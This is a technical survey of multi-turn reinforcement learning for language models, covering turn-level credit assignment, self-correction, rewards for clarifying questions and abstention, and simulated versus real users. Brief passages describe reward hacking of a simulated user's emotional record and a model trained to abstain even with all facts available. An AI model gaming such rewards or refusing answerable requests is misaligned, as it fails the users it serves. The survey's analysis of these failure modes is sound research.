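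The direct solution is to generate several replies at every turn and compare only those with the same history. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, tried this with MT-GRPO and found it workable for two turns. With G replies per turn and K turns, it needs Gᴷ⁻¹ rollouts, so a single task with eight replies per turn and five turns needs 4,096 conversations. Longer dialogues need a way to estimate each turn's value with less computation.

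### ArCHer's critic for whole replies

In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) use one algorithm to learn how good each whole reply is and another to learn which tokens to write.

At the upper level, a critic learns Q and V. It moves its estimate of Q(h, y) towards

r + γ × V(h′)

where r is the reward at this turn, if any, and the discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. It moves V(h) towards the average Q of the replies that the current policy would write. In Mia's case, suppose the critic already puts V at 0.8 for histories in which the user has just mentioned the free rolls. The question that drew out this fact then gets a value of about 0.8, even in the conversation that later fails through a slip in the arithmetic. At the lower level, the advantage Q − V serves as a reward at the end of each reply, and an ordinary policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities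 of its tokens.

Treating a reply as a single action reduces the number of steps over which the final reward has to be assigned. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, a token-level critic's error in estimating advantages is larger than a reply-level critic's by a factor of about the square root of the reply's length. A critic can also learn from old conversations, because the user's response to a given reply doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, whereas PPO discards its conversations after each round of updates.

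In the Twenty Questions test, GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, served as the policy and had to identify one of 157 words by asking yes-or-no questions. A small model trained on example games answered them, and the policy lost a point for every question until it named the word. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring the average score just above −17, whereas ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper's headline figure of a hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from this comparison, but −17 is a weak score, since plain imitation reached −16.8 in a separate experiment on stored games. ArCHer's advantage over imitation of the best 10% of games is stronger evidence for the method. In the online tests, this imitation improved quickly and then stalled, while ArCHer kept improving and finished ahead on four of the five tasks.

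ArCHer was less reliable when it learned only from stored games. Its best version scored −14.1, against −15.4 for imitating the best games, but a version that used the ordinary policy-gradient step scored −20, the worst possible result. Without new games to correct it, a critic can overrate replies that the stored data doesn't contain, and the policy then learns to write them.

The tasks were games and a simulated shop, and the models were far smaller than today's chatbots, though one variant worked with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies the same idea to newer agents by having PPO's critic assess whole turns instead of tokens.

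### SWEET-RL and hidden information

A critic that reads only the conversation has to score a clarifying question without access to the answer. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, point out that developers often have the answer during training and can give it to the critic but not to the policy. A critic given Mia's full problem could give a high score to the question about how many rolls she sells, because that question asks for the missing fact.

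To test the idea, they built ColBench, which has two tasks. In the programming task, the model receives a rough description of a Python function and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. The simulated user reads a reference solution and answers in natural language, and ten hidden tests check the final program. In the design task, the model writes a web page, and the simulated user describes how it differs from a reference page.

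SWEET-RL begins with a stored collection of conversations, 15,000 for programming and 6,000 for design. It pairs a better and a worse conversation about the same task and trains the critic on the pair. For the programming task, the critic is itself a language model, and its estimate of a reply's advantage is

A(h, y, c) = (1/L) × log [π_critic(y | h, c) / π_ref(y | h, c)]

where c is the hidden information and L is the number of tokens in the reply. The loss is −log σ(β × difference), where the difference is the sum of these advantages over the better conversation minus the sum over the worse one. Only the conversations' final scores enter the loss, so nobody has to label individual turns.

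In the second stage, the policy generates 16 candidate replies for each stored history, and the critic ranks them. A random reply from the top half is labeled as chosen, and a random reply from the bottom half as rejected. The policy then trains on this pair with the ordinary single-turn DPO loss.

SWEET-RL therefore trains entirely through preference pairs. The critic's loss closely resembles that of multi-turn DPO, but adds the hidden information and divides by length. The policy's loss is DPO itself. The model holds no new conversations during training, and the researchers excluded PPO from their comparison because it requires them. SWEET-RL takes the decision process and the idea of an advantage for each turn from reinforcement learning. It is best understood as a way of choosing better pairs for DPO, and its results support credit assignment more than they support using reinforcement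 learning instead of preference training.

All trained models in this table started from Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often a model's page came closer to the reference page than GPT-4o's did.

| Model or training | Programs that passed all tests | Win rate in design |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no questions allowed | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B in conversation | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
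| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o in conversation | 40.4% | 50.0% |

SWEET-RL's entire lead in programming comes from the hidden information. Without it, the success rate fell to 31.2%, which is still better than supervised fine-tuning but below multi-turn DPO. Without the division by length, the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies, and the success rate fell to 3.6%. The critic also needs plenty of data, and with only 3,000 conversations SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO.

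The SWEET-RL paper also reports an off-policy experiment that trained the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B on the 8-billion-parameter model's conversations. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the larger model's success rate from 35.0% to 31.9%, because it copied the weaker model's replies word for word. Multi-turn DPO raised the rate to 41.8%, and SWEET-RL raised it to 45.6%.

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) gets a similar signal without training a critic. A copy of the policy reads extra guidance about the task, and the method compares the probabilities that the policy and the copy assign to each reply. It adds up the differences over each turn and uses the totals to divide the final reward among the turns. This can make a turn's share larger or smaller but cannot make a positive share negative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 89.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household.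 Li attributes the gain to combining the probability differences turn by turn, since they were not enough on their own.

### A reward for every turn

If a developer can score individual turns, the model can be rewarded closer to the turn that earned the score. Wei, Zeng and colleagues compared three arrangements: a reward only for the final answer, a single final reward that also includes the scores of the earlier turns, and a separate reward at the end of each turn. They call PPO with separate rewards MT-PPO. In their experiments, a turn is a search query or a move in a game, and a search engine or a puzzle takes the place of the user.

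PPO builds its advantages from successive changes in the critic's prediction:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

The advantage of a token is its own temporal-difference error δ plus the δs of later tokens, which count for less the further away they are. In ordinary PPO, the reward r is zero until the final token, so every earlier δ depends on the critic's value estimates. MT-PPO adds a reward at the last token of each turn.

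Wei, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine, using the much larger GPT-OSS-120B to score each turn. Across seven sets of questions, MT-PPO, which used these turn scores as well as the final reward, answered 44.7% correctly, against 43.2% for PPO with only the final reward. The gain is small, and the turn scores gave MT-PPO access to a stronger model's knowledge, which PPO lacked. MT-PPO also trained more steadily. Turn-level rewards made a larger difference with GRPO, in a simple task with one search and one answer. MT-GRPO, which rewarded each turn separately, reached 50.1% correct, while GRPO reached 33.5% when the turn and answer rewards were merged into one final reward. With a reward for the answer alone, GRPO ended at zero, and the model had stopped using the search tool.

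Training on turn scores can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers split each conversation into separate single-turn examples and trained on those, accuracy fell to 29.3%. The model earned high scores for its turns but still gave wrong answers. Similarly, a dialogue model could earn rewards for good clarifying questions but make poor use of the answers. Training on single-turn preference pairs has the same weakness.

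*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes IGPO, a method that scores turns without a judge. It measures how much each turn raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer, $72, a probability of 0.05 before its question and 0.6 after the user's response, the turn earns 0.55. The last turn earns the ordinary reward for the final answer. The method requires one extra pass through the model per turn, as *A²TGPO* (2026) notes. It helps with unanimous groups, because four failed conversations can still differ in how much they raised the probability of the correct answer.

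If we simply add up scores based on changes, the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. *TRACE* (2026), which uses a logarithmic version of the same idea, points out that a model therefore can't raise its total by padding the conversation with useless turns.

The idea does not fully carry over to sharded conversations, because the user reveals another fact at every turn whatever the model does. The probability of $72 would rise even after a bad guess, and the guess would be credited for the increase. Comparing rollouts that receive the same facts would remove some of this effect.

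Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested IGPO against simpler training. They trained search agents with GRPO and changed only how it assigned credit. GiGPO compares steps taken in similar situations across different rollouts, and Tree-GRPO branches a rollout partway through and compares the branches. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Hermes and XML are formats for calling the search tool.

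| Model and format | Final reward only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The plain final reward had the best average in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it with the strongest model but did very badly with the weakest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's probabilities are too unreliable to serve as a reward. The comparison shows that finer-grained credit does not always improve results. It is weak evidence about long conversations, where a final reward should work worst, because these agents made between one and three searches per question on average.

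The largest effect came from adding missing documents to the collection the model searched. The standard collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, and adding it raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of algorithm did. Without that evidence, the model sometimes earned its reward by recalling or guessing the answer, which taught it nothing about searching. In dialogue, a simulated user who fails to supply a necessary fact would do the same harm, since the model could then earn the reward only by a lucky guess.

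### Learning to correct an earlier answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest conversation in which a model has to correct its own earlier reply. The model solves a problem, reads a fixed message saying there might be an error in its solution, and tries again. The message is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

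"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tests supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on data the model generated itself, using problems from MATH. One version, STaR, used conversations in which the model had successfully corrected a mistake. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. Each also had a variant with added examples in which both answers were right. The paper then introduces SCoRe, a reinforcement-learning method developed in response, which appears in the last row of the table.

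| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

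Supervised training failed for two reasons. The first is that the model trained on stored first attempts but then had to correct its own. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model became better at correcting the stored attempts and worse at correcting its own. In a programming test that isolates this effect, Pair-SFT scored 59.8% and SCoRe 60.6% at repairing faulty programs written by another model. When each model had to revise its own programs, Pair-SFT's accuracy fell by 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

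The second reason is that the model learned to keep its first answer. The extreme case was Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples, where no second attempt changed the outcome. On-policy data doesn't solve this problem. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers. On the training problems, giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward as learning to correct mistakes, and it is easier to learn.

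SCoRe makes this trivial second attempt less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and adds a strong penalty for any change in how the model writes its first:

reward of attempt 2 − β₂ × (KL divergence of attempt 1 from the original model)

The model can't improve its result by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second attempts, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With α = 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2 to the reward, turning a right answer into a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

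Taken literally, this gives a total reward of 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and only 2 for two right answers, which could train a model to get the first answer wrong. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were 60.0% correct both with and without the bonus. Removing the bonus lowered second-attempt accuracy to 62.6%, and skipping the first stage lowered it to 61.4%. Reinforcement learning on single answers gave the best first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% on the second attempt.

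Most of SCoRe's benefit on MATH comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected only 14.5% of the problems it first got wrong, compared with just under 10% for the untrained model. The task is harder than a typical dialogue in one way, because the second message contains no new information. A user who mentions the 12 free rolls gives the model something definite to work with. SCoRe also covers only one round of revision, and its second message always suggests that the first answer may be wrong, which a user who simply adds a fact doesn't do.

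### What each method needs

| Method | New conversations during training | Source of the reward | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A group for each task | Verifier or reward model | None |
| ArCHer | Yes, but it also reuses old ones | Score for the task | Critic |
| SWEET-RL | None, only new replies to stored histories | Final scores of stored conversations | Critic and reference solution |
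| MT-PPO | Yes | Verifier and a score for each turn | Critic and a judge or rules for scoring turns |
| IGPO | A group for each task | Verifier | Correct answer in text form |
| SCoRe | Yes, two attempts at each problem | Verifier for both attempts | None |

A developer who has a good simulated user and tasks with checkable answers can use any of these methods. Without a simulated user, the developer can still use SWEET-RL, the offline version of ArCHer, SCoRe (whose second message is always the same) or training on fixed histories. Many conversations have no correct answer, which rules out verifiers and IGPO's probabilities.

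### Turn credit in dialogue since 2026

Most of the experiments above use search engines and games because scoring them is easy and takes few resources. In 2026, several groups applied credit assignment to conversations with simulated people.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests that leave out necessary details. It gives a turn more credit when the user's response to it has a larger effect on the model's next action, measured by comparing the model's probabilities for that action with the response visible and hidden. Unlike IGPO, this doesn't require a known answer. Because a response can also change the model's behaviour for the worse, the method combines this score with the final result of the task, adjusting the balance during training. On tasks that include clarifying a user's intent and writing code together, it beat methods based on GRPO by 14% to 16%.

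*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that a method called ITPO derives credit for each turn implicitly, without a separately trained critic. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it performed about as well as methods with such a critic and used much less computation.

Emotional support is harder, since no program can check whether a reply was comforting. *MICA* (2026) gives each reply an immediate score and also counts how the rest of the conversation went. It compares immediate scores across the group and long-run results separately at each turn, so it needs no critic and avoids the exponential growth in computation that comes from branching at every turn. *EIBench* (2026) takes its turn scores from the simulated user, which keeps a record of the user's emotions and relationship with the assistant and updates it after every reply. A reply earns a reward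 if it improves the recorded state, so *EIBench* needs no separate judge. However, the same simulator supplies both the user's messages and the reward, so a model could learn to improve the simulator's record in ways that would not help a real person.

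## Rewarding models for asking and waiting

Credit assignment only divides up the reward a developer has chosen. If that reward counts only correct answers, asking for a missing fact earns nothing itself. Several research groups have therefore also rewarded models for asking questions or for abstaining, which means declining to answer because necessary information is missing.

### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

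Suppose the user in Mia's problem has not yet mentioned the 12 free rolls, and a verifier scores the model's next reply immediately. A lucky guess gets a reward of 1, while a wrong guess or a sensible question gets 0. If one reply in a GRPO group of eight is a lucky guess, its advantage is +2.65 and every other reply gets −0.38, including any that asked how many rolls Mia sells. Training therefore makes that question less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems discourages questions even more consistently, because every problem is complete and asking never helps.

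Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, observed this effect in Qwen2.5 models. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models answered incomplete requests more often and asked for clarification less. In untrained models of several sizes, final accuracy was higher in conversations where the model first attempted an answer later. This is only a correlation, because the researchers compared different conversations and didn't make any model wait.

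The argument is weaker when the reward comes at the end of a whole conversation. An early guess then earns nothing, and if it makes a correct final answer less likely, training should eventually discourage it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, argue that rewarding accuracy alone still pushes a model to attempt a full solution at every turn. Their results give this some support. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on sharded conversations with a reward only for a correct final answer. When a necessary fact was missing, the trained model pointed this out 17.4% of the time, down from 23.0% before training. But it got better at reaching the right answer by the end of the conversation, and its multi-turn ratio, with the concatenated prompt as the divisor, rose from 58.8% to 64.3%.

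### ICPO and problems with missing conditions

ICPO, the method that Wang, Mu and colleagues propose, adds incomplete problems to ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, removes one or two conditions from a mathematics problem so that nobody could solve it. The model in training writes eight replies, and DeepSeek-V3 sorts them by type. The reward is

- for a complete problem, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise;
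- for an incomplete problem, 1 if the reply asks for clarification, discusses the problem, hedges or refuses, and 0 if it attempts an answer.

The rest of the training is standard GRPO. The researchers compared ICPO with ordinary reinforcement learning using problems from the same source. The single-message column averages six sets of mostly competition-level problems, whereas the sharded conversations use easier school problems, so the two columns can't be compared.

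| Model and training | Single-message accuracy | Sharded-conversation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

Wang, Mu and colleagues report that ICPO improves multi-turn performance by an average of 75%, and in places they describe this as a gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows that the 75% is the average gain over the untrained models, which was 93% for the smaller model and 56% for the larger. The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are about 26% and 17%, respectively.

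Ordinary reinforcement learning raised multi-turn accuracy by 9.1 and 11.8 points, more than half of ICPO's total gain in each case. These gains make it hard to accept the researchers' claim that ordinary training impairs multi-turn conversation. The training made the models more overconfident, but it also made them better at mathematics, and the second effect was larger.

ICPO's remaining advantage seems to come from how it treats incomplete problems. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied, so the researchers also tested four techniques that counteract this. The best brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 51.6% in sharded conversations, 3.8 points below ICPO.

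The method takes little compute because it trains on single messages and needs no simulated user. But this also means the model doesn't practice using the facts that arrive after it asks. The reward also doesn't distinguish a useful question from a vague reply, since "How many rolls does Mia sell?" and "I can't be sure" both receive a reward of 1.

### RLAAR and conversations without an answer

Li, Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole conversations. In their method, RLAAR, the model receives one piece of a task per turn and replies each time. Some conversations eventually supply every piece, while others stop early with at least one piece missing. Only the last reply earns a reward:

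- in a solvable conversation, 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise;
- in an unsolvable conversation, 1 if the reply contains the word "Abstain" and 0 otherwise.

By default, 10% of the training conversations are unsolvable. The model can't predict which turn will be the last, so to do well in both solvable and unsolvable conversations, it has to assess at every turn whether it has enough information to answer.

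Early in training, the model rarely reaches a correct answer in long conversations, so RLAAR starts with complete problems in a single message and records the model's average reward. It then splits tasks over two turns and adds another turn whenever the average reward reaches 80% of the single-message average. A model that earned 0.85 on complete problems would need 0.68 to move from two turns to three. After the five-turn stage, training continues with conversations of random length.

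The researchers trained three models with GRPO on 1,000 mathematics and 1,000 programming problems. They also fine-tuned two of the models on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a form of supervised learning called distillation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The concatenated prompt is again the divisor in the ratios.

| Task | Sharded score before | Sharded score after RLAAR | Ratio before | Ratio after distillation | Ratio after RLAAR |
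|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.8 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| Python functions | 35.0 | 44.8 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 70.9 |
| Database queries | 46.1 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 81.4 |
| Tool calls | 48.5 | 52.3 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 53.7 |
| Average | 50.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 |

The average score on the concatenated prompt was 80.9 before training and 81.4 afterwards, so the ratio did not rise because of a fall in the single-turn score. The largest gain was on database queries, which were not in the training data, so some of what the model learned carries over to other tasks. The model still lost nearly half its score on tool calls.

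Distillation barely changed the average ratio, but this is a weak test of supervised fine-tuning because the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a ratio of only 56.6% on these tasks, lower than Qwen3-8B had before training. A student that copies a teacher with the same problem is unlikely to overcome it, so a stronger model is not automatically a good source of multi-turn examples. The result doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work on conversations chosen because the assistant waited and then answered correctly.

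To measure abstention, Li, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the model recognised that an unsolvable conversation lacked information. Qwen3-8B did so 33.5% of the time before training, 49.0% after distillation and 73.4% after RLAAR. In one example, a user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. A model without RLAAR immediately assumes he wants ten plants, and its final answer, 10 vines, is wrong. The model trained with RLAAR lists the information it needs, abstains until the user supplies it, and then correctly answers 21.

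### Too much abstention

Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving a problem, so the share of unsolvable conversations matters a lot. Li, Chen and colleagues varied this share for Qwen3-1.7B and kept everything else the same.

| Share of unsolvable conversations | Multi-turn ratio | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
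| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

With half the conversations unsolvable, the model abstained in 92.8% of the cases where it should have, but its ratio fell to less than half its value before training. It had learned to abstain even when it had all the facts. The abstention score covers only unsolvable conversations, so a developer who relied on it alone would choose the worst model in the table.

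A rough calculation may explain why this happens. Let m be the share of unsolvable conversations and p the model's success rate in solvable ones. The average reward is (1 − m) × p for a model that always answers and m for one that always abstains. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of the sharded mathematics and programming tests. At that success rate, always abstaining gets a higher average reward than always answering once m exceeds about 0.23. In the experiment, the ratio began to fall sharply when m was between 20% and 30%. Distinguishing the two kinds of conversation would get a higher reward than either strategy, but it is harder to learn. The best share of unsolvable conversations therefore probably depends on how good the model already is, and the default of 10% may not suit other models or tasks.

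The results also depend on how quickly the conversations get longer. Without the gradual increase, the ratio was 63.2%. Adding a turn when the reward reached 80% or 90% of its starting level gave about 72%, but a threshold of 60% gave only 40.9%. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that with a low threshold the model moves on before it has learned enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model that skipped the early stages entirely still reached 63.2%.

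RLAAR's user also provides the next piece of the task no matter what the model writes, so the model loses nothing by abstaining and never has to work out what to ask. In a real conversation, a user who receives only a refusal may not know what is missing.

Two papers from 2026 base rewards on the question the model asks. *When and What to Ask* rewards correct answers and questions that target the missing information, and penalises final answers that come too early. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* gives a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request and an equal penalty for asking when the model should answer or answering when it should ask. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus, so the model can't earn one by never asking. Much like IGPO, the method then scores each question by how much the user's response raises the probability of the correct answer, but it takes that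 probability from a frozen model. A question about the flavour of Mia's rolls would score close to zero.

### CollabLLM and simulated continuations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, don't reward questions directly. They score each reply by what happens after it. The model writes a reply y to the history h, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

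reward(y | h) = average of [S − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + J]

S measures how well the conversation achieved the user's goal, for example whether the final program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the text that the user has to read and write. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was. The reward is an estimate of Q(h, y), the expected value of a reply, but Wu and colleagues stop each simulation after at most two further turns to save computation. They run three simulations per reply.

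For mathematics and code, λ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 400 tokens loses 0.2 and one of 2,000 tokens or more loses 1. Suppose asking about Mia's rolls leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, in conversations of 400 tokens with an engagement score of 0.9. The average reward for asking is then 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.5. If guessing leads to a correct answer 30% of the time, in conversations of 1,000 tokens with an engagement score of 0.5, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3. Asking earns 1.2 more, but only 0.5 of that comes from better answers. Another 0.3 comes from shorter conversations and 0.4 from higher engagement scores, since an engaging manner can add as much to the reward as a correct answer.

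One of the paper's examples shows why it helps to look ahead. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. The ordinary model writes one immediately and adds unrequested steps, such as removing common words. CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the ordinary reply because it looks more complete. A test of the code gives both replies zero, since one is wrong and the other contains no code. The question scores clearly higher only when the replies are judged by simulated continuations of the conversation.

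Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning on the best-scoring replies, PPO and DPO. In online DPO, the model takes part in the simulations during training. The researchers also built three tests in which GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal: reproducing one of 100 articles, solving one of 600 programming problems or solving one of 200 hard mathematics problems. BLEU measures how much wording the final document shares with the article.

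| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Programs that pass tests | Mathematics accuracy | Engagement on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

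The paper's main result is an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the prompted model, an average of relative gains from a low starting point. On mathematics, the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% is eight more problems out of 200, and on programming the gain is about 12 out of 600. Engagement rose far more than task performance, as we might expect from a reward that includes an engagement score. The tests have no single-message version, so we can't tell from them how much of the multi-turn gap CollabLLM closes.

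CollabLLM also asks too often. Wu and colleagues tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages that was also used in the experiments on action-based contrastive self-training. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, but it also did so on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If 10 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, it would make roughly 5 useful requests for clarification and 25 unnecessary ones.

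### CollabLLM's study with people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, story or personal statement with an anonymous assistant. Each participant had at least eight exchanges with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the original model.

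This is better evidence than a simulation, but the set-up favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants made notes before they began, and were told to share these gradually instead of pasting them in at once and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. People writing for themselves might paste in everything they have or ignore the questions. The participants also rated their own documents, and creative writing has no correct answer to check, so the study can't show whether asking prevented mistakes. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

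### What simulated users leave out

CollabLLM's training depends on GPT-4o-mini behaving like a real user. GPT-4o-mini is prompted to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort, but also to supply the necessary information when the assistant asks for it. Questions may therefore be less useful with real users than with this simulated one. In Mia's case, if real users ignored half the questions and the model then did no better than by guessing, asking would lead to a correct answer 55% of the time instead of 80%.

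Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The people played airline or shop customers, and the same GPT-5.2 agent served everyone. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulated users also tended to give several details at once and were less likely to complain when something went wrong.

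The study also raises doubts about automatic rewards. The human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's program recorded as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it recorded as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark, and some may arise because customers don't notice errors such as a wrong flight booking. Even so, training on such a reward would often push a model away from what its users want.

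*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller overall difference. On 18 shopping tasks chosen so that a GPT-4o agent succeeded half the time on average with a simulated user, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants from the United States. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user predicted the second group's results less accurately. Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. This may partly be an artefact, because they defined the hardest tasks as those on which all five simulated attempts had failed, and a new set of attempts could only do as well or better.

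Real users are also harder to deal with than simulated ones in ordinary chatbot conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with about 1,000 real dialogues and found that simulated users rarely reproduce the communication problems real users introduce. In mental-health conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that models only prompted to play a user lack the negative and resistant behaviour of real users.

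A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users a question to ask and had the assistant say it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the other cases, GPT-4o began to answer the question itself, as an assistant would.

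Naous and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's messages in about 344,000 real conversations. As the assistant in sharded mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, varied its pace and often added extra demands.

The lower score isn't necessarily more realistic. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, while GPT-4o revealed 85%, and some of UserLM-8b's extra demands were not part of the task. An assistant can fail for those reasons without handling the conversation badly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that UserLM-8b resembled people less than GPT-4o did overall. They attribute the low success rates with specialised simulators like UserLM-8b to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

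Newer simulators can at least write convincingly. *TRACER* (2026) describes a test in which annotators had to tell a real dialogue from a simulated one. They succeeded over 98% of the time against general-purpose models but only 49.5% of the time against a specially trained simulator, which is no better than chance. This result shows that the simulator's text looks human, but not that an assistant trained with it would serve people better. All these comparisons concern testing assistants, so applying them to training is an inference.

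### The cost of asking

Each question takes the user time and effort, and CollabLLM's length penalty captures only part of this. Too many questions can annoy the user and also harm the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) tested agents on airline and shopping tasks with different limits on the number of clarifications. Success rose from about 15% when none were allowed to over 21% with a moderate limit, then fell with a higher limit because the extra exchanges seem to have distracted the agent.

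Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before making its recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given at the start. For example, the assistant might recommend a smart lock that someone else would install, as required, but not within the one-week deadline.

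People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including those with mistakes. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. The recommendations fitted these people's stated preferences better, which may explain part of the effect but doesn't justify accepting recommendations that broke requirements.

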